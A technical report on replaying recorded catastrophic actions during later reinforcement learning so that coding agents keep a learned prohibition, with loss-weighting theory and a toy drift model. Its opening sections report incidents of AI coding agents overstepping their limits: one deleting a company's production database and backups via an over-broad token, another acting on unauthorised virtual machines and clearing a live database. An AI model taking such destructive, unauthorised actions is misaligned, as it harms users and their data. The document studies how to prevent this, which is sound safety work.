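# Replaying catastrophic negative examples during later reinforcement learning

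## Why later training can undo a learned prohibition, and what replay is meant to do

Replaying catastrophic negative examples is meant to keep an artificial agent from losing a learned prohibition while it learns something else. A developer first uses recordings to teach the agent to avoid a catastrophic action, meaning one whose harm is severe or irreversible and which a good agent should almost never take. The developer then mixes those recordings into a later stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

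Suppose a developer is training a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. The developer collects several hundred logs in which such agents deleted a production database, the live database that a company's customers depend on. The developer gives every deletion a low reward and trains the agent on the logs until it almost never issues the deletion command. The developer then runs 200,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, rewarding the agent when its program passes the tests. The agent now writes better code, but nobody knows whether it is still as unlikely to delete the database, because the second stage neither tested whether it would nor rewarded it for not doing so.

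On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) when it ran into a problem with credentials. It used an access token with much broader permissions than the token's purpose required, and deleted the storage volume with a single call that needed no confirmation. The case shows the damage such an action can do, but it isn't evidence that the model had learned a prohibition and then lost it, because the broad token and the missing confirmation step would have let any agent make the same mistake.

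### Why an action the agent never tries goes uncorrected

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the situation as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or part of a word). A command that deletes a database is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, usually once, at the end of the episode.

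Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current policy. It is off-policy when they come from another policy, such as an earlier version of the model or a different model, and the policy that produced a stored sample is its behaviour policy. The first stage in the example is off-policy, because the developer trains on other agents' logs. The second is on-policy, and it uses a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the network's weights θ in the direction that raises the expected total reward J:

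$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\,Q_\pi(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $A_t$ in situation $S_t$, and $Q_\pi(S_t,A_t)$ is the expected reward after taking it. The subscript on the expectation means that the average is over episodes the current policy produces. The developer estimates this average from a batch of those episodes. Each action in the batch contributes a term that pushes its own probability up or down, but an action that isn't in the batch contributes no term, even if its consequences would have been terrible.

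If the deletion has a probability of one in a million per episode and carries a penalty of 1,000, it lowers the expected reward by 0.001 per episode. But almost every batch of a few hundred episodes contains no deletion, so training on it applies no pressure against deleting. The rare batch that does contain one pushes strongly against it.

If the deletion occurs with probability p in each of the second stage's N independent episodes, the expected number of deletions is pN, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

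| Probability of a deletion per episode | Expected deletions in 200,000 episodes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | about 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | about 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | practically certain |

If the probability of deletion is one in a million, the developer would need about three million episodes for a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. A deployed agent can easily handle more sessions than that. At a million similar sessions a day, it would delete about one database a day at the lowest probability in the table and about a hundred a day at the highest.

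The table also suggests a limit on how far the probability of the prohibited action can rise undetected. Once it is well above one in 200,000, the second stage starts to produce its own negative examples, which can bring the probability back down. This only works if the reward penalizes the harm. A reward based on whether a program passes its tests may not penalize wiping a database that the tests never open.

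The probability of damage per episode also has two factors: how often the agent can do the damage, and how likely it is to do it when it can. Suppose one coding task in 1,000 gives the agent a way to reach a production database, and the agent deletes the database in one of every 1,000 such tasks. The probability of a deletion is again one in a million per task. If no training task gives the agent a way to reach such a database, its probability of deleting one it can reach could rise to one half without a single deletion occurring in training.

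### How the probability can rise in the meantime

The missing correction would do no harm if the deletion's probability stayed where the first stage had left it, as it would in a table with a separate entry for every situation. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) note that tabular agents never forget what they have learned about their environment. Their own neural-network agents kept returning to disasters they had stopped encountering. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update meant for one situation also shifts its behaviour in others.

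Reinforcement learning researchers call this side effect churn, which *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines as unexpected change in a network's outputs for situations outside the small batch it has just trained on. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each action and choosing the one with the highest estimate. In a typical run, a single gradient update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would need, and the median answer was 1,000. Even in Pong, after the agent had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

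The same mechanism applies to language models, which also share weights across situations, but that figure does not apply to them. Atari agents of this type switch actions completely when one value estimate overtakes another, while a language model's probabilities can shift gradually. Schaul and colleagues also found less churn where the gap between the best and second-best action was wider, which suggests that an action with a very low estimated value should be harder to bring back than a mediocre one.

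Reward can push the drift toward the prohibited behaviour. Suppose the coding stage rewards agents for finishing quickly. Its updates then strengthen habits such as skipping confirmations, working around locks, or clearing files without asking. If the network represents these habits as a single tendency to act boldly, the same updates also make it more likely to delete the database, even though no database was deleted during that training.

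OpenAI has documented a harmless example of such a spillover. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which applied only when the prompt asked for that personality. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with it. A spreading habit is easier to detect than a weakening prohibition, but the example shows that a reward in one setting can change behaviour in another.

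The evidence on destructive actions is more ambiguous. In simulations of its internal coding traffic, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, ran its cleanup on three others without asking, and may have destroyed uncommitted work. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is part of the cause. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that users also complained of lost data in July 2026, including a developer whose live database the model had cleared by running destructive tests. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks would be expected to strengthen this kind of persistence. But comparing two finished models cannot isolate the effect of one training stage, and OpenAI does not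 claim that the model unlearned an earlier lesson.

Shared weights can also help safety. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the domains they trained on. For agents that use tools, Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, finds that safety training largely persists through later training for helpfulness. Erosion, in which a suppressed action regains probability during later training that does not target it, is therefore something to measure in each case rather than assume.

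### Catastrophic forgetting and two families of remedy

The erosion of a learned prohibition is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, which *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) defines as the failure in which new experience overwrites previous experience. The term usually refers to lost skills, such as when an agent learns a second game and can no longer play the first. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) notes that forgetting can also compromise safety in language models. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) applies the term to models that lose safety behaviour after fine-tuning on entirely benign examples. A prohibition is especially vulnerable because, as the agent gets better at avoiding the disaster, a smaller share of its experience concerns that disaster.

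Replay, also called rehearsal in the continual-learning literature, adds data from the earlier training stage to the batches of the later one. The replay share is the fraction of the batch, or of the total loss, that comes from old data. Rolnick and colleagues used replay in CLEAR, a method for agents that learn several tasks in turn. CLEAR trains on-policy on new experience, so that the agent can still learn, and off-policy on stored experience, with an added term that trains the network to imitate its own recorded behaviour. When the stored behaviour is catastrophic, such as a recorded deletion, imitation would teach the agent to repeat it, so the example has to enter the loss as something to avoid.

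Regularisation stores the old model instead of the old data, and adds a penalty that holds the current policy or its weights close to that earlier, safer version. The best-known form, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight mattered to the earlier task and penalises changes to the important ones more heavily. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats regularisation as a special case of replay that stores parameters. Estimating importance across billions of weights is difficult in practice for large language models, and *MSSR* (2026) gives this as one reason why replay, which only changes the data, has become the more practical choice. Replay also did better than elastic weight consolidation in the experiments of *SuRe* (2025) with the language model T5, but those experiments measured accuracy on a sequence of tasks, not the probability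 of a rare and harmful action.

### What a developer can store

The developer of the coding agent could carry any of three objects into the second stage, and they teach in different ways.

- **The full negative trajectory.** This is the complete log: the task, the commands up to and including the deletion, and the low reward. It guarantees that the later stage sees the catastrophic action, whatever the current policy would do. It is also off-policy, and increasingly so. The importance ratio measures the gap: the probability of the sample under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. If the agent in the log had a 1% chance of issuing the command and the current one has a chance of one in a million, the ratio is one in 10,000. Staleness counts how many updates the current policy has had since the sample was generated.

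- **The safety preference pair.** This holds two responses to the same situation, with the safer one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For the database it might set a request for confirmation against the deletion. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, so the pair also teaches what to do instead. The rejected half need not come from a real incident. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), a safety-training method for models that handle images as well as text, has a model produce it by deliberately spoiling the choice or use of tools.

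- **The situation alone.** Here the developer discards the old action and rebuilds the circumstances in a sandbox: the failing task, the broad access token, the reachable database. The current policy then acts afresh and receives a reward for what it does. OpenAI did something close to this for an earlier coding model, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes. Its models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits, so the training included a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and the agent earned a reward for leaving them in place.

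Storing only the situation keeps the training on-policy, but the agent may not repeat the bad action when the situation is replayed. If the agent deletes the database one time in 1,000 when it has the chance, 20,000 rebuilt situations would yield about 20 deletions to penalise, compared with the 0.2 expected from 200,000 ordinary tasks in the earlier example. If it does so only one time in a million, the rebuilt situations would probably yield none, and the agent would only receive rewards for behaving well. *SaFeR-ToolKit* uses stored worked examples for supervised training, then preference pairs, then a separate set of inputs with no stored responses, for which the model generates its own.

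### What the evidence has to settle

Whether replay is needed depends on how much of a prohibition ordinary later training removes, and Plaut's result is a reason not to assume the loss is large. Studies of language models commonly measure this loss as a rise in attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. If the loss is worth preventing, a developer must choose how much of the later training to spend on replay. Too little may not protect the prohibition, but too much takes training away from the new task and can lead to over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Old recordings can also be hard to learn from. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, warns that replay methods generally struggle to use past data when the current policy behaves very differently from the one that produced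 it. This applies to recordings of a disaster because a policy that has learned to avoid the disaster no longer behaves in the way that led to it.

Most of the evidence on these points is indirect. A direct test would train an agent on recorded disasters, put it through a long stage of reinforcement learning in which those disasters never occur, with and without replay, and then measure how often it takes the catastrophic action when it has the opportunity. The published studies mostly test related settings. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines replay directly, but its later stages are supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies given answers and never samples its own actions. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the initial safety training and ordinary fine-tuning afterwards. Much of the work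 on old samples in language-model reinforcement learning concerns mathematics problems, where a bad sample is a wrong answer and the current policy still produces many of them.

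## Theory: how hard a stored negative pushes as the policy moves away from it

The loss function determines how strongly a stored negative in a training batch lowers the probability of the recorded action. Some losses push equally hard however unlikely the action has become. Others push less as its probability falls, and one common loss stops pushing after only a small drop. These differences determine whether a stored negative can protect a policy that has already learned to avoid the action, and whether replaying it for a long time damages the policy.

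### From REINFORCE to a weight for each loss

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It samples an episode from the current policy and changes the network's weights by the reward times the gradient of the episode's log-probability. Suppose the developer of the coding agent takes a log in which an agent deleted the database and gives it a reward of −1. Let x be the situation and y the recorded deletion. Let p be the deletion's probability under the current policy, μ its probability under the behaviour policy, and ρ = p/μ the importance ratio. Six common losses then all produce an update of the same form:

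$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,w\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and w is a weight that depends on how likely the deletion is now. The losses differ only in w and in their effect on other responses.

**Naive off-policy REINFORCE** treats the old log as if the current policy had just produced it, so w = 1 at all times.

**Importance sampling** multiplies the log's update by ρ to correct for changes in the policy since the recording. If the deletion is now ten thousand times less likely than it was for the recorded agent, its update is divided by ten thousand. This makes the average update equal to the on-policy one, but a few samples with very large ratios can dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling therefore caps the ratio at one, which gives w = min(ρ, 1). The cap does not affect actions that have become less likely since the recording.

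**PPO clipping** comes from proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that the clipped objective removes the incentive to move the ratio ρ outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For a negative example, the weight is ρ while ρ is at least 1 − ε, and zero below that. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the log stops contributing to the gradient once the deletion's probability has fallen more than a fifth below its recorded value.

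**Unlikelihood training** minimises −ln(1 − p). Differentiating this loss gives w = p/(1 − p), so the weight depends on the action's current probability, not its probability when it was recorded. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method to stop language models from repeating themselves.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** needs a pair of responses. The derivation by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gives the gradient

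$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\big(\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of an earlier policy, and β sets how quickly the weight changes as the policy moves away from it. If the chosen response keeps its reference probability, the rejected response has weight w = ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β), leaving out the constant factor β, where ρ is the rejected response's current probability divided by its reference probability.

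**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** uses the DPO loss without the chosen response. It comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives the weight w = 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β), which is twice the DPO weight under the same assumption.

The table gives each weight for a deletion that the recorded agent had a 1% chance of issuing, assuming that the recorded agent is the reference model for DPO and NPO.

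| Loss | Weight w | As likely as at recording | Ten times less likely | Ten thousand times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive off-policy REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated importance sampling | min(ρ, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | ρ if ρ ≥ 0.8, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood | p/(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
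| DPO, β = 1 | ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β) | 1 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

In DPO and NPO, β strongly affects how fast the push against a stored negative fades as the policy moves away from it. At β = 1, the push fades about as fast as it does with importance sampling. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it is still at more than half its initial strength after the action has become ten thousand times less likely. With β close to zero, NPO is naive REINFORCE on negatives alone.

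The reference model matters as much as β. If the developer replaces the recorded agent as the reference with the policy from the end of the first training stage, which already deletes only one time in a million, ρ resets to one and the NPO weight returns to full strength. A DPO weight can also fall because the safe response becomes more likely. If the policy becomes ten times more likely to give the safe response while the deletion keeps its recorded probability, the weight at β = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

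Unlikelihood is the weakest of these losses against a rare action because Welleck and colleagues designed it to suppress repetitions to which a model gives too much probability. With greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, 43% of short word sequences in their standard language model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The weight in unlikelihood grows with a token's probability, so training concentrates on these overconfident repetitions. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) considered the push at high probabilities too strong, because it also fell on punctuation and other tokens that a model is right to be sure of. They bounded the penalty at 1/(2 − p), which also reduces the weight at low probabilities to about a quarter of that in ordinary unlikelihood. This suits their method,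 which penalises tokens that the model has just generated and that are therefore seldom very improbable.

### Why a constant push has no stopping point

A weight of one looks attractive for a catastrophic action, since the developer wants the probability as low as possible. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show what goes wrong. With rewards of +1 and −1, naive training on stored data maximises, on average,

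$$J=\sum_{\tau\in T^+}\mu(\tau)\ln\pi(\tau)-\sum_{\tau\in T^-}\mu(\tau)\ln\pi(\tau)$$

where τ is a trajectory and T⁺ and T⁻ are the sets of good and bad ones. The first sum can never exceed zero, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. The second part has no such ceiling. Cutting the probability of one bad trajectory from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the objective by exactly as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a million. Training can therefore keep improving the objective for ever by making the same recorded deletion still less likely. To do so it has to drive the network's logits (the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities) towards minus infinity, and eventually the model stops producing sensible output. On-policy REINFORCE avoids this because a policy that almost never produces a trajectory almost never trains on it.

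A common adjustment is to subtract a baseline c from every reward. In on-policy training the baseline only reduces noise, but in off-policy training it changes what the policy learns. Proposition 3.1 of the paper splits the loss into four parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\mu,c}(\pi)=C+R^+_\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+_R\,\|\,\pi)-R^-_\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^-_R\,\|\,\pi)-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as the second distribution's probability for something that occurs under the first approaches zero. The proof splits the sum of μ(τ)R(τ) ln π(τ) into terms with positive rewards and terms with negative rewards. It then rescales each group into a distribution, $\mu^+_R$ or $\mu^-_R$, that weights each trajectory by the size of its reward. The factors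 $R^+_\mu$ and $R^-_\mu$ are the total sizes of the two groups.

The constant C does not depend on the policy. The second term pulls the policy towards the successful recordings. The third pushes it away from the bad ones, and since a divergence has no upper limit, this term can lower the loss indefinitely. The last term comes from the baseline, and it pulls the policy towards the behaviour policy as a whole if c is negative and pushes it away if c is positive.

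A sufficiently negative baseline therefore stabilises training, but Le Roux and colleagues point out that in general it has to match the lowest reward in the data. The worst trajectories then have a weight of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. Catastrophic penalties make this problem worse. If a deletion has a reward of −1,000 and a successful task has a reward of +1, a baseline of −1,000 removes the deletion from the loss and trains the policy to imitate every successful log with a weight of 1,001.

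Their own algorithm, TOPR (tapered off-policy REINFORCE), changes the weights instead. Good trajectories keep a weight of one, as in supervised fine-tuning, so the policy can learn them quickly even when they are improbable. Bad trajectories get the truncated importance ratio, which can fall to zero. TOPR therefore weights a stored negative the same way truncated importance sampling does, and the two methods differ only in how they weight successes.

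It might seem safer to give the negative weight a small floor, so that the policy never loses the lesson entirely. Proposition 3.2 rules this out. Suppose the weight never falls below some floor a. Once the ratio ρ is below a, a bad trajectory with reward R contributes

$$-\mu(\tau)\,|R(\tau)|\;a\left(1+\ln\frac{\rho}{a}\right)$$

to the objective. As ρ approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the contribution to plus infinity, which is the naive problem again. Without a floor the contribution is −μ(τ)|R(τ)|ρ, and the best that training can do is raise it to zero. The size of the floor affects only the speed. With a floor of 0.01, a hundred replays push as hard as one naive replay, but they still have no point at which to stop.

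Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from studying unlearning. The usual unlearning method was gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its prediction error on the examples it should forget, and is the same as the naive negative update. For a logistic regression model whose training examples barely overlap, they prove that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

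They then tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They first trained Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, on all 200 authors, then tried to make it forget some. When they removed 1% of the data, gradient ascent came closest to success at the sixth update and then quickly got worse. When they removed 10%, only NPO combined with continued training on the remaining authors meaningfully forgot the material while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Rafailov and colleagues had seen a related problem in preference training, where removing the weight from the DPO gradient could make the model degenerate.

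### TOPR on mathematics problems

Le Roux and colleagues tested the theory on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder problems from high-school competitions. They had the language model Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems and 32 to each of the 7,500 MATH ones. Correct answers received a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The model then trained for one pass over its stored solutions, with no baseline and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The data became increasingly off-policy as training went on.

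On GSM8K, naive REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's outputs no longer contained a recognisable answer. PPO made little progress because most of the samples soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO did well, but TOPR did considerably better. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the share of problems the model solved in one attempt. Training on only the correct GSM8K solutions was stable but reached a substantially lower accuracy than TOPR with the wrong ones included, so the model was learning from the stored negatives.

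Accuracy also depended on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers compared two sets of 50,000 solutions, one 10% correct and the other 50% correct, and used the baseline to vary how much the correct ones counted. With both sets, accuracy peaked when the effective share of correct solutions was 10–20%. When correct solutions counted for very little, truncated importance sampling lost accuracy that TOPR could recover, because TOPR keeps raising the probability of correct solutions that have become unlikely.

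A further experiment tested the cap on the ratio. Importance sampling without a cap matched TOPR under the standard settings, which limited the size of each update and used data in which about one-third of the answers were wrong. The researchers then raised the proportion of wrong answers to 60% and loosened the limit on updates. TOPR still improved the model, but uncapped importance sampling made it worse, with 31% of the trained model's solutions bad, compared with 12% of the original model's.

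The method also worked over several rounds of generating new solutions and training on them. In one version, the researchers kept a single correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the data with wrong ones. This model solved 79.6% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, against 75.4% when they sampled solutions uniformly. In a separate test, they trained the 8B model to check solutions to MATH problems. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and the share of unusable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Weighting the votes among 32 candidate solutions by these verdicts raised the accuracy of the final answer from 55.5% to 61.5%.

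These results support the theory's account of why constant weighting fails, but they do not test the replay of a long-suppressed action, because the stored solutions came from the same model at the start of each round and wrong answers were common throughout. Le Roux and colleagues leave data from a different policy to future work and expect it to cause numerical difficulties. Deletion logs from other agents are data of this kind. The best proportion of correct answers describes the balance within a single task, so it cannot be used to decide how much of a new task's training should go to replaying an old lesson.

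### Reading group-relative REINFORCE as an off-policy method

Much reinforcement learning on language models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Developers usually regard GRPO as an on-policy method that tolerates slightly old data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives GRPO's basic update without assuming anything about where the responses came from.

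Their derivation begins with a modest goal: raise the reward while staying close to the current policy $\pi_t$. The best solution multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward, so that π(y) is proportional to $\pi_t(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$, where τ sets the strength of the pull towards $\pi_t$. For any two responses, the quantity

$$a_i=r_i-\tau\big(\ln\pi(y_i)-\ln\pi_t(y_i)\big)$$

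must then be the same. The researchers define a loss as the sum of the squared differences between these quantities over all pairs in the group. At the current policy the two logarithms cancel, and a single gradient step on this loss is

$$g\;\propto\;\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

This is the ordinary group-relative update for K responses with average reward $\bar r$, and the argument holds even if some of the responses are stored ones from earlier.

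The derivation justifies putting a stored deletion into a group, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 0, 0.8 and 1, which the behaviour policy chose 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.58, and the update pushes the three actions' logits by −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. These pushes stay the same as the policy learns. The second action gains more than the third at every step because it was so common in the data, and the policy settles on it although the third is better. The worst action's logit falls at a constant rate, as in naive REINFORCE.

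Group averaging can also cancel the effect of replayed negatives. If a developer fills a group with eight recorded deletions that all have a reward of −1, each reward equals the average and none of the deletions has any effect. If the group instead contains one deletion and seven safe responses with a reward of +1, the average is 0.75, so the deletion has an advantage of −1.75 and each safe response has +0.25. A stored negative therefore pushes the policy away only if its group includes responses with higher rewards, and how hard it pushes depends on which responses the developer includes.

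Yao and colleagues also tested which part of GRPO keeps it stable on old data. On GSM8K, with the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, removing the importance ratio made almost no difference as long as clipping remained, but removing clipping led to collapse. Widening the clipping range sped up learning without instability in every setting except the strictest, where the model could train only on data from its initial version. That setting is the closest to replaying a fixed set of logs.

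This result agrees with Le Roux and colleagues on what stability requires, although their method depends on the ratio. Both methods let the weight on a suppressed negative fall to zero, but importance sampling lowers it gradually while clipping cuts it off. Within the usual clipping range the ratio stays fairly close to one, so leaving it out changes little. The choice between clipping and importance sampling still matters for a catastrophic action, because a clipped negative exerts no push while the action's probability climbs from one in a million to almost 80% of its recorded value.

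Some methods replace clipping with a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the data. Yao and colleagues show that two such methods, one from the developers of the Kimi models and one from Meta, are equivalent to the group-relative loss plus this kind of penalty. Both are risky to use on recorded disasters. The Kimi method penalises the squared change in a response's log-probability. For a deletion with an advantage of −1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.2, the downward push reaches zero when the ratio is about 0.007, and below that the penalty raises the deletion's probability again. The Meta method lowers the baseline, which adds a term that trains the policy to imitate every stored response, including the deletion.

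### A toy model of drift and replay

The following calculation is this report's own illustration, not a published result. It shows how these weights behave while later training makes deletion more likely. Suppose an agent can either delete the database or do something else. The logit z of deletion sets its probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training on other tasks raises z by 0.001 per step. Each step also replays one recorded deletion with weight w, which lowers z by 0.05 × w × (1 − p), and so by at most 0.05. The factor 1 − p is the derivative of ln p with respect to z. When the deletion was recorded, the agent had a 1% chance of deleting the database.

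With ratio weighting, w = p/0.01 as long as p is below 1%. The logit stops moving when the two forces are equal:

$$0.05\times\frac{p}{0.01}\approx0.001\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx0.0002$$

With unlikelihood, w(1 − p) equals p, so the push and drift balance when 0.05p = 0.001, or p = 0.02. At that point the agent deletes the database twice as often as the recorded agent did. With naive weighting, the push stays close to 0.05 and the drift at 0.001, so the logit falls by about 0.049 per step without limit. With PPO clipping, the probability rises to about 0.008, where the weight switches back on and keeps it from rising further. NPO with β = 1 settles near p = 0.0001. With β = 0.1 it settles around 10⁻²², which is practically the same as never settling.

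In general, the probability of a ratio-weighted negative settles at its recorded probability times the drift, divided by the maximum push. Replaying twice as many recordings in each step doubles the maximum push and halves the resting probability to 0.0001. Replaying one recording every ten steps reduces the average push to a tenth and raises the resting probability to 0.002. At one every hundred steps, the average maximum push is 0.0005, which is less than the drift, so replay only slows the deletion's return. Replay fails at this rate because the ratio is capped. Without the cap, the push would keep growing as the deletion's probability rose above its recorded value, but so would the risk of a single example disrupting the whole update.

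The strength of the protection also depends on the recorded probability. If the log came from an agent that deleted the database half the time, the same amount of replay would let the new policy settle at a 1% chance of deleting it. With ratio weighting, a recording of a rarer mistake gives stronger protection, because the same current probability produces a larger ratio.

The next table follows the deletion from a starting probability of one in a million, with one ratio-weighted replay per step.

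| Training steps | Probability without replay | Probability with ratio-weighted replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0000027 | 0.0000027 |
| 5,000 | 0.00015 | 0.000085 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.0002 |
| 15,000 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |

For the first thousand steps, replay makes no visible difference. Its push on the deletion is 0.000005 at the start, 200 times smaller than the drift. A developer who ended the experiment at step 1,000 would conclude that the recordings were useless, but by step 10,000 replay has reduced the deletion's probability about a hundredfold.

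A vanishing gradient is therefore not by itself a failure. A ratio-weighted negative has almost no effect while the action is well suppressed, and its push grows in proportion to the action's probability if the action returns. If an unusual batch raised the probability of the deletion from its resting level of 0.0002 to 0.002, the next replay would push ten times as hard as the drift. Importance sampling has this property because it imitates on-policy training, which corrects a common mistake more than a rare one. Unlike on-policy training, replaying a recording supplies some of this correction at every step. It helps to check the action's current probability alongside the gradient, because a PPO-clipped negative has a gradient of exactly zero both at one in a million and at seven in a thousand.

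However, ratio weighting does not preserve the level that the first stage reached. The deletion's probability began at one in a million and rose to 200 times that. Holding it at one in a million with the same recordings would take 200 times as much push. Ratio weighting is also slow to suppress an action initially. Without any drift, it would need about 200,000 replays to bring the deletion from 1% down to one in a million, while naive weighting would need about 184. This suggests first suppressing the action with a stronger loss that has a clear stopping point, then maintaining the suppression with a ratio-weighted loss.

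### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model's largest omission is shared weights. It treats the drift as a fixed number and assumes each push affects one logit. In a real network, the drift comes from the gradients of thousands of other tasks and can speed up, stop or change direction, and replaying the deletion can also alter other outputs. Replay could also hold the deletion at its resting probability in the recorded situation while the deletion becomes much more likely in one that no log covers, such as a different database tool or a differently worded request. A low probability on the stored examples would then be weak evidence of a low probability in deployment.

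Replaying one recorded deletion may also make the policy less likely to destroy data in other ways. Countering the task updates may then take a weaker push than the toy model assumes.

The optimiser also affects how hard a replayed negative pushes. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW, which they used in their unlearning experiments, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, so the effect of a replayed example depends on the size of its gradient relative to the rest of the batch. If a replayed deletion has a weight of 0.02, its gradient may be small beside the noise from hundreds of coding tasks, and a limit on the size of each update shrinks both. Increasing the penalty from −1 to −1,000 would strengthen the push, but one log could then dominate a batch whenever the deletion became more likely.

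Stability can also depend on terms missing from the toy model. Pei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with their bounded unlikelihood penalty and a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the second penalty, the model drifted sharply and training collapsed at around step 120, even though the loss on each negative was bounded.

The toy model treats the deletion as a single action. For a command of many tokens, the importance ratio can shrink exponentially with its length, so many implementations weight each token separately.

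## Theory and tests: where the probability goes when an unlikely action is pushed down further

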